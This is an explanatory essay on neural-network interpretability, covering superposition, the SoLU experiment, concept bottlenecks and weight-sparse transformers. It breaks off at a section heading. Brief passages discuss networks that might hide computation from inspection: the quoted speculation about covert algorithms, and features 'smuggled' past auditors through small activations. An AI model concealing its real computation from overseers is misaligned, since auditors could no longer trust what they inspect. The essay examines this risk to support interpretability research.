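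They worked this out for a model that adds up the squares of its inputs, each multiplied by a measure of importance, instead of reconstructing them. Features can share dimensions only if their kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a feature is usually zero and occasionally large, is above 3. For features with evenly spread values, this means that each must be present less than 60% of the time. That is close to the 4/7 above, but the two models differ too much for this to mean much. At p = 0.1, features share if their importance is between about 12% and 100% of the level at which a feature gets a full dimension.

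### From shared dimensions to mixed neurons

Capacity doesn't change when you rotate all the feature directions together, so it doesn't measure whether features line up with neurons. A feature with a whole dimension to itself may still be spread over several neurons. The basic toy model can't show whether features line up with neurons either, because nothing in its hidden layer makes one set of axes special.

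Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the hidden layer, which gives it real neurons. They used ten features of decreasing importance and five neurons. At each level of sparsity, they trained 1,000 models and examined the one with the lowest loss. When each feature was present at least half the time, all five neurons were clean. When each was present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had their own neuron, and the other two neurons jointly encoded the next three features. At 12%, one clean neuron was left, and below about 8% there were none.

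The hidden ReLU served no useful purpose in this task, which limits how much we can learn from it about real networks. In another experiment, the model had to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons, which requires the nonlinearity. When features were present 30% of the time, all neurons were clean. At 3%, most were still clean, but a few were highly mixed and represented features of low importance. At 0.1%, all were highly mixed.

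This experiment is the clearest demonstration that a layer can contain both clean and mixed neurons because of how it divides its space. The result is also a concern for safety work. Importance here means effect on the loss, so a feature that matters a lot to an auditor but seldom affects the model's predictions is the kind that would end up in a mixed neuron. Many neurons in the experiment also had one large weight for a main feature and small weights for others, so they would look clean to anyone who checked only their strongest activations.

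It is less clear how much of this applies to large models. Elhage and colleagues cite some observations that fit. In InceptionV1, for instance, the share of mixed neurons increases with depth, as one would expect if later layers detect rarer things. But they say it is very unclear what generalises to real networks, and *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) says only that the toy models show superposition occurs in "at least some situations". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also mentions work arguing that mixing can arise by accident even when there is room for every feature.

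### The general form: "Interpretability isn't free"

*Interpretability isn’t Free*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, extends this kind of reasoning to language models. Its author was responding to the SoLU experiment, in which Anthropic researchers changed a model's activation function to make its neurons cleaner. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training puts a model under strong pressure to make use of every neuron.
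2. If the superposition hypothesis is true, the model has more concepts than neurons because the extra concepts are useful.
3. There are then too few neurons for each concept to have its own.
4. So if the size and architecture stay the same, a model with only clean neurons should perform worse.

The post's author thought it might be possible to untangle the concepts some other way without losing performance, but didn't know of a method. The author expected this to require a larger model, perhaps exponentially larger, because each combination of active neurons in a layer could encode a different concept. Sparse autoencoders are now the best-known attempt to untangle them.

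The post's author calls the argument a simple and intuitive model that hasn't been formalised, and is not confident in its conclusions. In footnotes, the author limits the claim to the current approach to language models and acknowledges having no formal definition of "the same architecture". The author counts a model with SoLU as having the same architecture as one with GeLU, a standard activation function. But without a definition, if someone found a design that was both clean and competitive, a defender of the argument could always call it a new architecture. One commenter suggests that models could even be made interpretable without reducing performance, because modules with clear interfaces might help training to escape poor solutions and coordinate the model's parts.

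Capacity supplies some of the missing mathematics for a single layer. It also shows how little we can learn from the argument about how much a clean unit raises the loss. In the two-feature example, requiring a clean unit raises the loss by 25% if the features are present half the time, and makes it about nine times as high if they are present a tenth of the time. To do this calculation for a language model, we would need to know how rare and important its features are, and Elhage and colleagues list estimating both as an open problem.

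The post also quotes a more alarming reaction from the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who wondered whether interpretability methods might encourage covert algorithms, where a network looks simple but hides its real computation. The capacity argument predicts that the leftover features will be crowded together because capacity is limited, but it gives no reason to think that training will favour concealment as such.

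### What the argument takes for granted

The conclusion depends on the layer having a fixed width. If you add a third dimension to the example with three features, each feature can have a capacity of 1 and nothing needs to be mixed. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories, using very wide MLP layers in which only eight neurons can be active at a time. These neurons are much easier to interpret than those of an ordinary model with the same loss. The researchers attribute this to the limit on active neurons, because widening an ordinary model helped only a little. A tighter limit raises the loss, but extra width can offset the increase. They estimate that layers must be about 2.3 times as wide to cut the active neurons from 64 to eight without raising the loss. When they compressed one of these MLPs into a dense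 counterpart, each new neuron mixed about 150 of the old ones.

Elhage and colleagues add that the real constraint is the cost of computation rather than the number of neurons. Some designs, such as mixture-of-experts models, skip most of their neurons on any given input. A model that computed only its active neurons could split a mixed neuron into several clean ones with little extra computation.

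*Interpretability isn't Free* replies that there is no natural limit to the number of useful concepts. Training can always find finer distinctions that each lower the loss slightly, so any new neurons would also come to represent mixtures of concepts. The toy models give this some support. In an experiment with 400 equally important features, doubling the number of hidden dimensions doubled the number of features the model stored. But Elhage and colleagues also expect any particular feature to get its own neuron in a large enough model, if features differ in importance. Greater width may therefore be a good way to get clean neurons for the features that matter most to the loss, but not for a whole layer.

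The argument also assumes that every feature is worth keeping. If a layer with two dimensions drops its third feature, the other two can have a clean neuron each. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy models by adding a penalty on the total activation of the hidden layer, which in effect deletes the features below a certain importance. This raised the loss, consistent with the argument. They point out, though, that the first small reduction in superposition should barely raise the loss, because training stops at a level where slightly more or less superposition makes no difference to it. How much a deleted feature matters also depends on the model's use, since a system that only sorts invoices could presumably do without most of the features a chatbot needs.

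Finally, the argument holds only if the displaced features have nowhere else to go. Each layer has its own capacity, so a feature that loses its place in one layer might find room in another. If the next layer has a spare neuron, the third feature can move there, and all three features will have clean neurons. The argument then fails as a claim about the whole model. But the other layer may already be full, or the feature may end up in the residual stream, where superposition is also possible and there are no neurons to inspect. An auditor would then find a clean layer and could easily conclude that the model had no other features. "Softmax Linear Units" describes a similar suspicion about a single layer, where features that did not line up with any neuron may have been essential to the model's performance and easy to overlook.

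## The SoLU experiment: more interpretable neurons, and features hidden from view

In June 2022 a team at Anthropic tried to make the neurons of ordinary language models cleaner by changing one operation in each MLP. The team had found MLP neurons very hard to interpret and, despite a lot of effort, had understood almost nothing about the first MLP layer of any model. They reasoned that people who reverse-engineer neural networks have an unusual advantage, because they also get to design the networks they study. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes how the change made many more neurons easy to interpret, and why the team came to suspect that it also made other features harder to see.

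### Competition between neurons

The operation they changed is the activation function, the nonlinear step that turns a neuron's total into its activation. Many transformers use GeLU, which is approximately

GeLU(x) = x · sigmoid(1.7x)

Sigmoid gives a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 for large positive inputs and close to 0 for large negative ones. GeLU therefore keeps most of a positive total and very little of a negative one, and it treats each neuron separately. The researchers replaced sigmoid with softmax, which converts a whole list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. They called the result a softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

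SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

For neuron i, this is xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer.

The neurons' shares now add up to a fixed amount, so one neuron's share can grow only if others shrink. The exponential gives neurons with larger totals a disproportionately large share. If the totals are (4, 1, 4, 1), the activations are approximately (2, 0, 2, 0). The large totals are four times the small ones, but the large activations are about 80 times the small ones before rounding.

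This rule shrinks a feature that depends on many neurons more than a feature that depends on one, because the many neurons must split the shares. Compare the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, −2, 2, −2), which both have length 4 (the square root of the sum of the squares). The first input represents a feature with its own neuron. That neuron's share is about 0.95, so the output is (3.79, 0, 0, 0), which has almost the original length. In the second input, two neurons each get a share of about 0.49, so the output is roughly (0.98, −0.02, 0.98, −0.02), which has length 1.39. GeLU would shrink the second input less, to about 2.74, by removing the negative numbers.

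If later layers need a strong signal, training therefore favors moving a feature onto a single neuron. Competition is tougher in a real layer, which has thousands of neurons. Among 3,072 neurons, with all the other totals at 0, a neuron needs a total of about 8 to get half of the shares. In their larger models, the researchers divided each layer into blocks that ran on different processors, so neurons competed only within their own block. Informal checks suggested this made little difference.

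### Restoring the lost performance

On its own, SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but it substantially reduced performance. The models performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. The superposition hypothesis would predict this.

The researchers then added a LayerNorm directly after SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a list from each of its numbers and divides the results by the list's standard deviation. (In practice it usually also multiplies each number by a learned scale and adds a learned constant, which I will leave out of the arithmetic.)

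 They hoped that it would correct the scale of the activations and make training easier, and it removed almost the whole penalty.

To measure this, they trained pairs of models, one with SoLU and one without, with 1 to 64 layers and up to about 50 billion parameters. They expressed each difference in loss as an effective model size. If a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters had the same loss as an ordinary model with 2 billion, its effective size would be 2×. The SoLU models with LayerNorm were always between 0.95× and 1.05×, and the largest was at 1.01×. Results on seven standard tests were also similar overall, although SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Training took less than 1% longer.

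The researchers later suspected a less welcome reason for the recovery. Multiplying the whole list by any positive number doesn't change LayerNorm's output, so LayerNorm cancels any shrinkage that affects all the neurons by the same factor. With four neurons, its output always has length 2, unless the four numbers are identical.

| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
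| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.79 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | (0.98, −0.02, 0.98, −0.02) | 1.39 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | 2 |
| Sum of both: (6, −2, 2, −2) | (5.89, −0.001, 0.036, −0.001) | 5.89 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.57, −0.58) | 2 |

LayerNorm makes the spread-out pattern as strong as the concentrated one again, so the model can still use it. But when both features are present, the spread-out one nearly vanishes, and each neuron's output is within about 0.01 of its value for the concentrated feature alone. This happens because LayerNorm can undo the shrinkage of a whole list, but not the increase in one neuron's value relative to the others.

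Elhage and colleagues describe something like two tiers of features. Features with their own neurons dominate whenever they are present. Features spread over many neurons have a large effect only when no feature with its own neuron is active, and LayerNorm then amplifies them. The researchers said LayerNorm might allow superposition to be "smuggled through" in small activations.

The algebra has another consequence. Softmax divides every neuron's exponential by the same sum, and LayerNorm cancels that division:

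LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The division therefore has no effect on the model's output, but it does change the activations between SoLU and LayerNorm, which the researchers inspected to judge whether neurons were interpretable.

### Sixty neurons from each model

Interpreting a neuron thoroughly can take a very long time; other researchers had devoted two papers to a handful of curve detectors in an image model. Elhage and colleagues wanted to compare hundreds of neurons, so they measured only whether a person could quickly find a plausible interpretation for each one.

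For each neuron, an evaluator typically saw 20 snippets of text, each a few paragraphs long, with the tokens that activated the neuron highlighted. The evaluator had one to two minutes to look for a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase relating to music. The neuron counted as interpretable if that rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

The evaluators had helped write the paper, so they had a stake in the result. To guard against bias, they saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each came from. At each of five model sizes, they judged 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model. They also judged 60 from a 16-layer control model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660 neurons.

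| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The control model's share was about halfway between those of the ordinary and SoLU models of the same size. Some of the improvement may therefore come from LayerNorm rather than SoLU, though 60 neurons are too few to tell how much. With samples of 60, the difference between two such percentages has a standard error of about 9 points. The 25-point gap, which recurred at four sizes, is too large to be explained by which neurons happened to be sampled. The 9-point gap at 64 layers could easily be due to chance.

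The researchers did not know why the largest model benefited less. They thought it seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which an evaluator might not recognise in two minutes even if the neurons were clean. Another possibility is that SoLU works less well in very deep models. The size of the drop is also uncertain because the sample was small. Still, it would be risky to assume that the result for smaller models holds for models larger than 50 billion parameters.

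One of the three evaluators found a larger effect than the others. All three rated about 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable, but this evaluator rated about 20% of the ordinary neurons that way, while the other two rated about 40%. When the researchers discussed this after the test, they thought this evaluator had been less willing to ignore small activations. That would fit how SoLU works, because it shrinks small activations before evaluators see them, but the ratings don't show whether those activations matter to the model.

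### What the cleaner neurons made visible

The percentages would mean little if the interpretations were mostly illusions. The best evidence that some are real comes from the one-layer model, where a neuron can affect the output only directly, so researchers can calculate from the weights which tokens it makes more likely, apart from complications due to LayerNorm. One neuron was active on base64 text, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Its weights made mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely. The researchers had based their interpretation on the text that activated the neuron, so its agreement with the neuron's effect on the output is a separate check.

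Larger models had different kinds of neurons at different depths. Early neurons often assembled tokens into meaningful units. One responded to "ing" when it completed "Trending", and three others responded to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not in English. Middle neurons tended to represent more abstract properties, such as a number that counts people rather than things. Late neurons often split a word into the tokens the model had to write, the reverse of what early neurons did. One was active on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next part of "stragglers".

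The researchers did not compare these neurons systematically with those in ordinary models, and they said they had little confidence in most of the individual interpretations. Still, they had been unable to find most of these things before they trained SoLU models, especially in the early layers. SoLU therefore seems to have been useful for exploring models, even if the percentages exaggerate how clean the neurons were.

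### Unrelated text at low activations

To look for hidden features, the researchers collected examples that activated a neuron weakly, moderately or strongly, and compared them before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples were unrelated to the apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before. The difference was greatest among examples that activated the neuron weakly.

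The worked example shows how this could happen. Before LayerNorm, the first neuron's activation is 3.79 for the concentrated input and 0.98 for the spread-out one, about a quarter as much. After LayerNorm, the values are 1.73 and 1, so the spread-out input produces more than half as much activation as the concentrated one. Someone who sorts texts by how strongly they activate the neuron would find the unrelated text much higher on the list.

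One author examined a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He judged whether about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm fitted this interpretation. At low activations, unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm. He did this informally and knew which examples came from before or after LayerNorm, so his expectations may have influenced the result. The team still believed the effect was real because it was so striking.

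Even if the count is accurate, it covers only one neuron, and the unrelated activations may not represent features. When a layer's activations are all small, LayerNorm amplifies all of them, including noise that the rest of the model ignores. To show that the small activations contain useful features, researchers would have to remove those activations and find that the model's predictions get worse in a way that makes sense.

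Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the SoLU paper, suggested looking for such evidence in a small SoLU model he had released. In *200 COP in MI* (2023), his list of open problems in mechanistic interpretability, he proposed checking how much LayerNorm's scaling varied between inputs, and looking for neurons that activated little before LayerNorm but had a large effect on the output. He also suggested looking for tokens where the whole MLP had a large effect but no single neuron did.

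Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, tested these ideas on a one-layer model at a hackathon. The scaling did vary, growing with the length of ordinary sentences and of a prompt that repeated the word "ice". For strings of random words, it began to fall after about 25 tokens. They then removed, after LayerNorm, the 10% of activations that had been smallest before it, and measured the change in loss. No group of small activations stood out as unusually important. They also looked at positions where the MLP mattered but no neuron was much more active than average. LayerNorm amplified these no more than it amplified random positions.

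They found no compelling evidence for the hypothesis and considered the question open. This result is only weak evidence against hidden features. They warned that the work was hurried and the code might contain errors, and they were not sure they would have recognised evidence of smuggling in their results. Removing one neuron may also hardly affect the loss if a feature is spread over hundreds.

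### How far the experiment supports superposition

Elhage and colleagues called their results the first real evidence for superposition over other explanations of mixed neurons, but described that evidence as circumstantial. Performance fell when they discouraged the model from spreading features over several neurons and recovered when LayerNorm let it do so again. They did not directly observe a layer with more features than neurons.

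The hidden features alone would not establish this, because features that are only rotated relative to the neurons would behave the same way. The patterns (2, −2, 2, −2), (2, 2, −2, −2) and (2, −2, −2, 2) are at right angles to one another, so three features can use them without interfering. SoLU shrinks each pattern to a length of 1.39, and LayerNorm scales each back up to 2, as it would if the layer were overcrowded. For Shi and colleagues, superposition requires overlapping directions and a single decoder that can still recover each feature to a stated accuracy, but the SoLU experiment tested neither condition.

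The large drop in performance is more informative, because it suggests that the models didn't have enough neurons for all their features. If they had, training could have given each feature its own neuron, and SoLU would have had no spread-out features to suppress.

But SoLU can also weaken features that have their own neurons. If two are present at once, the input might be (4, 4, 0, 0), which SoLU turns into about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0). Each feature loses about half its strength because the other is there. SoLU alone could therefore harm a model with no superposition if its layers often need several features at once. LayerNorm would repair some of that harm by rescaling SoLU's output.

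The researchers' original reason for adding LayerNorm also remains plausible, since small or uneven activations can make a model harder to train even if later weights could in principle compensate. Replacing LayerNorm with multiplication by a constant for each neuron could separate this from the hidden-feature explanation, because it would correct the average scale without amplifying inputs with weak activations more than others. If performance still recovered, the hidden-feature explanation would lose much of its support.

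So the experiment fits the superposition hypothesis, which accounts for several of its results together, but each result has another possible cause. The capacity argument gives a separate reason to expect crowding, but it does not show how much of the 30–50% penalty was due to crowding.

### "A double-edged sword"

Elhage and colleagues judged SoLU an improvement overall because it let them understand many more features than before. They also called it a "double-edged sword". They thought the features without their own neurons were arguably harder to study than in an ordinary model, and that someone who looked only at the activations before LayerNorm could miss these features and believe they had understood everything.

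Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants some interpretable neurons to start tracing circuits from is better off with 60 out of 100 than with 35, even if the remaining features are harder to find. The percentage of clean neurons is much less useful to an auditor who wants to show that a feature is absent. The paper doesn't establish which features get their own neurons, so the auditor can't assume that the important ones do.

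The researchers later became more pessimistic about the percentages. They had hoped that a neuron with clean strong activations would usually have a single meaning in general. In a note added after publication, they wrote that further experiments had made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations, and that they no longer considered the measure a good guide for developing monosemantic models.

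This caveat applies to SoLU in particular because the function increases large activations relative to small ones, and the evaluators looked mainly at large activations. A neuron could pass the test because it had become monosemantic, or because its other meanings had moved to activations too small to appear among the examples. The evaluators also saw few examples of text that fitted an interpretation but did not activate the neuron, so they would probably not have noticed if a neuron that seemed to respond to music was active on only some passages about music.

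### What became of SoLU

Researchers continued to find SoLU models convenient to study. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tests a method for explaining neurons automatically on a six-layer SoLU model, chosen because more of its neurons each represent a single feature. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) adapts SoLU to small image models to reduce interference between features. But SoLU did not become a standard component of language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU models uncommon and adds that the approach fails to explain the more complex neurons in later layers.

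SoLU models may differ from ordinary models in more than the legibility of their neurons. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) compares SoLU and GeLU models by stitching, which connects the early layers of one model to the later layers of another with a trained linear layer. If the combination works well, the early layers supply information the later ones can use. Joining two SoLU models gave the lowest loss, followed by joining two GeLU models. Both mixed combinations did worse, and feeding a SoLU model's early layers into a GeLU model's later layers did worst. The two kinds of model therefore seem to represent information differently, although standard performance tests barely show the difference.

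Later accounts often present the smuggling hypothesis with more certainty than the original experiment justified. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) summarises the finding as polysemanticity moving into other neurons and LayerNorm rather than disappearing. Elhage and colleagues suspected this, but their direct evidence was one unblinded count and a general impression of other neurons.

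Anthropic moved away from the approach. The team had initially expected a model without superposition to be possible but perform much worse, and thought even an impractical one would be valuable for research. By October 2023, Bricken and colleagues had concluded that changing the architecture could not produce fully monosemantic language models. Neurons had stayed mixed even in their models with only one active neuron at a time, so they turned to separating the features after training. Nanda later noted on his list of problems that this work had substantially changed which of them mattered.

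Their conclusion rules out perfectly clean neurons more clearly than it rules out useful improvements, and other researchers have kept trying to build models that are easier to interpret. Barez and colleagues think SoLU suggests that constraining one part of a network may leave the pressure to compress features intact. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by setting most of its weights to zero.

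## The case for building interpretability into the model

Researchers who still want to build models that are interpretable from the start either doubt that such models must perform worse or hope to make the performance loss small enough to accept.

### Rudin's denial that accuracy must suffer

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, reserve the word "interpretable" for models that are transparent by design, such as decision trees, and use "explainable" for models whose decisions are explained afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) for using interpretable models in decisions such as whether to grant bail or how to treat a patient.

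She objects that an explanation produced afterwards is a second model, whose outputs can differ from the first's. If it matches the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the people affected can't tell which group they belong to. Even when the two models give the same output, they may use different information. If the explanation matched the original perfectly, it could replace the original.

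Rudin also calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. One of her examples is predicting whether someone will be arrested again within two years. American courts have used COMPAS, a proprietary scoring system that can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, but a list of three rules did about as well on data from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The rules may still be unjust, but a defendant can see that they use age and sex, and can object.

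Her general reason is that many different models can usually fit a dataset with nearly the same accuracy. If the set of such models is large, it probably includes some that people can read, so it is worth searching for one. She adds that readable models help analysts find and fix mistakes in their data, which can make the next model more accurate. The asthma rule fits this point, since doctors noticed the problem only because one of the systems produced rules.

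Most of this evidence comes from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. A language model starts from tokens and has to form its own features, so nobody can write a short list of rules over its inputs. Rudin also discusses image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures and perform about as well as ordinary ones. But a large set of equally accurate models might not contain a readable one, and she concedes that finding one can take expertise and a lot of computation. Her argument gives a reason to look for a readable language model that is just as accurate, but whether one can be found is an empirical question.

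### Deciding from named concepts

Concept bottleneck models extend this approach to inputs without meaningful columns. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the modern version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). It has two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here g is the network that scores each named concept in an input x, such as an X-ray. The function f, often a simple formula, computes the answer ŷ from the scores ĉ alone. Training requires examples labelled with both the concepts and the answer.

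Suppose a model grades arthritis of the knee from 0 to 4. To keep the arithmetic short, say that it uses two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1, and the formula

grade = 2 × (bone spurs) + 2 × (narrowed joint space)

For one X-ray, the model scores bone spurs at 0.2 and narrowing at 0.9, so the grade is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.2. A radiologist sees an obvious bone spur that the model missed and changes the first score to 1, which raises the grade to 2 × 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8. She can correct the grade by changing one of the reasons for it, without knowing anything about the network that produced the scores.

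Koh and colleagues tested bottleneck models on knee X-rays and on photographs of 200 bird species. On the X-rays, the models were at least as accurate as a standard network. On the birds, the best one identified about 80% correctly, compared with about 82.5% for the standard network. They also simulated an expert's corrections by replacing some predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two concepts per X-ray reduced the typical error in the grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

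Accuracy therefore fell little or not at all on these tasks, though people had to label the concepts in the training images. The experiments also used tasks for which experts already had a good list of concepts, and no comparable list exists for everything a chatbot does. Doctors grade arthritis by looking at bone spurs and joint space, and guidebooks identify birds by the colour of their wings.

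### When a concept score contains more than its name

Concept scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after, a problem researchers call leakage. It arises because a score can take many values, and the second stage can use all of them. The decision can then depend on more than the named concepts, which the bottleneck is supposed to prevent.

Suppose worn cartilage affects the grade but is not on the list. The network could score bone spurs at 0.91 when the cartilage is worn and at 0.90 when it is healthy. A radiologist would read both as "bone spurs present". If the second stage adds 100 × (score − 0.90) to the grade, the 0.01 difference raises the grade by a whole point. If the radiologist then corrects the score from 0.90 to 1 because she is sure about the spur, the formula wrongly adds ten points.

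This is an exaggerated case in which training has produced a code, but leakage can also happen without one. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues tested whether a model could tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, whether the digit is a 4 and whether it is a 5. For any other digit, both concepts are false, so they don't indicate whether it is odd. Yet a model given only the two concept scores was right about 70% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A handwritten 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does, so a score for "is a 4" can help identify other digits.

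One remedy is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the second stage. This removes the information in the decimals, along with any accuracy that depended on it. Rounding isn't always enough, because the pattern of many yes-or-no scores can still encode something else, especially if the list includes concepts that have little to do with the task.

Leakage resembles the hidden features that researchers suspected in SoLU models. In both cases, the units people inspect look clean, but later parts of the model respond to small variations that the inspectors ignore. In the knee model, a large weight in the second stage amplifies these variations, as LayerNorm may do after SoLU. But a leaky bottleneck carries the extra information in the labelled scores themselves, whereas SoLU's hidden features would be spread across many neurons with small activations. Each unit in a bottleneck also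 has an assigned meaning, so researchers can round the scores, or choose a task on which the concepts are useless, and measure what still gets through. SoLU's neurons had no assigned meanings to test against, which is one reason the evidence for smuggling is much weaker than the evidence for leakage.

Some leakage occurs because the list of concepts omits something the task requires. De Santis and colleagues at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan tried to avoid this in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026). They start with an image classifier that has already learned the task, use a sparse autoencoder to extract the features it relies on, and name those features with a multimodal language model. They then train a bottleneck on the named concepts and limit each prediction to a few of them, which keeps the explanation short and limits leakage.

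In their tests, these bottlenecks were more accurate than earlier ones limited to the same number of concepts per prediction, but less accurate than ordinary classifiers. The method also gives people less control over the concepts. A doctor who writes the list knows what each concept means, but a language model may mislabel an extracted feature, which makes the bottleneck misleading even if nothing leaks.

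### Cleaner neurons at the same loss

Concept bottlenecks put readable units at one point in a model. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, instead tried to make the ordinary neurons of a small network cleaner without changing its architecture. They found models with the same loss but very different internals, a result that resembles Rudin's argument on a very small scale.

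The network has to recover 512 features that the researchers have squeezed at random into a list of 64 numbers. Each feature is present in one input out of 64, so about eight are present at a time. The list passes through a layer of neurons, whose number the researchers can vary, and a final layer turns the activations into estimates of the 512 features. Because the researchers know the features, they can measure directly how clean a neuron is:

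r = (response to its strongest feature) / (sum of its responses to all features)

A neuron that responds at 0.9 to one feature and at 0.1 to another has r = 0.9. Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic only if r was above 0.999.

They first noticed the effect of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. With 1,024 neurons, models trained at different rates reached the same loss, but higher rates produced many more clean neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one clean neuron each, five had two, and the other four had neurons that narrowly missed the threshold. Since there were twice as many neurons as features, lack of space did not cause the mixed neurons in the other models. Training had settled on one of several solutions with the same loss.

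The clean neurons had negative biases, which keep a neuron off until its input is strong enough. This is useful because 512 features in 64 dimensions interfere with one another and produce faint false signals. In one model, clean neurons typically did not respond to a feature until its strength reached about 0.4.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore started training with biases of about −1 instead of about 0. At first this turned every neuron off, which would have prevented any learning, so they let the biases shrink slowly until neurons began to respond. They stopped the shrinking for the second half of training so that the final model minimised only the ordinary loss. This made models highly monosemantic at every learning rate they tried.

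With 16 to 128 neurons, the cleaner models had about the same loss as the others. Their loss was slightly higher with 256, 384 or 512 neurons, and slightly lower with more than 512. The researchers tentatively suggest that mixed neurons compensate for having too few neurons, which is close to the capacity argument. Yet below 512 neurons the penalty was small or undetectable, and many neurons still became clean, so on this task, at least, much of the mixing that ordinary training produces is unnecessary.

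Giving every feature its own neuron took more computation because the models needed somewhat more neurons than features. Each neuron in this design has 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the neurons from 512 to 1,024 doubles most of the computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce the computation by removing connections at random, but removing even a moderate number raised the loss so much that a smaller network with all its connections did better with the same amount of computation.

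The cleanest models also contained some mixed neurons. The model with 64 input numbers had 65 neurons with positive biases that each responded to a large share of the features. The model with 32 inputs had 33 such neurons, and the one with 128 had 130. The researchers found that, as a group, these neurons slightly raise the estimate of each feature, in proportion to its strength, to correct for the chance that a faint signal is real. So a neuron that makes no sense alone can belong to a group with a simple function. But the researchers could not work out what the mixed neurons do in models made up mostly of them.

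The task favours clean neurons because the network has to output each feature separately. A language model has to predict the next token, and nobody knows its features in advance. On a second task, calculating absolute values, the cleaner models had a lower loss, but a negative starting bias alone did not reliably produce them. The researchers also briefly tried SoLU, found that it behaved differently, and dropped it without clear results.

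### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) applied a stricter constraint to real, though small, language models by limiting the connections between neurons. If a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, the model has a harder time spreading one concept over many neurons, and a person has fewer connections to follow.

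They trained transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number allowed over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Jermyn and colleagues had removed connections at random, whereas here training determines which ones remain. They also set a milder limit on activations, allowing only a quarter at each point to be nonzero.

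To see whether this made the models easier to understand, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could perform it to a fixed standard. They froze as many nodes (neurons and similarly small units) as possible at their average activation, so that the frozen nodes no longer carried information about the input. They measured the circuit's size by counting the remaining connections.

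Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss. When the researchers froze only the circuit and left everything else running, performance on the task collapsed. The circuits therefore passed a version of both the sufficiency and necessity tests from the start of this account.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and nine connections. Early in the model, one neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention component uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines which mark the model writes. The circuit's main components have only 41 connections to the entire network, including these nine. The researchers therefore hope that someone could trace such a circuit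 without knowing the task beforehand, which would help an auditor who doesn't know what to look for.

A second circuit shows how researchers can use an explanation to predict a failure. The circuit determines whether a list of numbers needs one closing bracket or two. It detects each opening bracket, averages the detector's signal over all the preceding text, and writes two brackets if the average is high enough. For the same number of opening brackets, the average falls as the text gets longer. Two among ten tokens give 0.2, but two among 100 tokens give 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability, which the researchers could not read, made the same mistake.

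The results were less clear for harder tasks. The components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other parts that have another 1,217 connections. They thought it would be difficult to trace this circuit without examples of the task. Some concepts also remained spread over several nodes that served other functions. Gao and colleagues suggest that their models may still be too narrow, with thousands of units compared with millions in the dictionaries that researchers train afterwards. Alternatively, a little superposition across a few nodes may be useful to a model however sparse it is.

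### What sparsity costs

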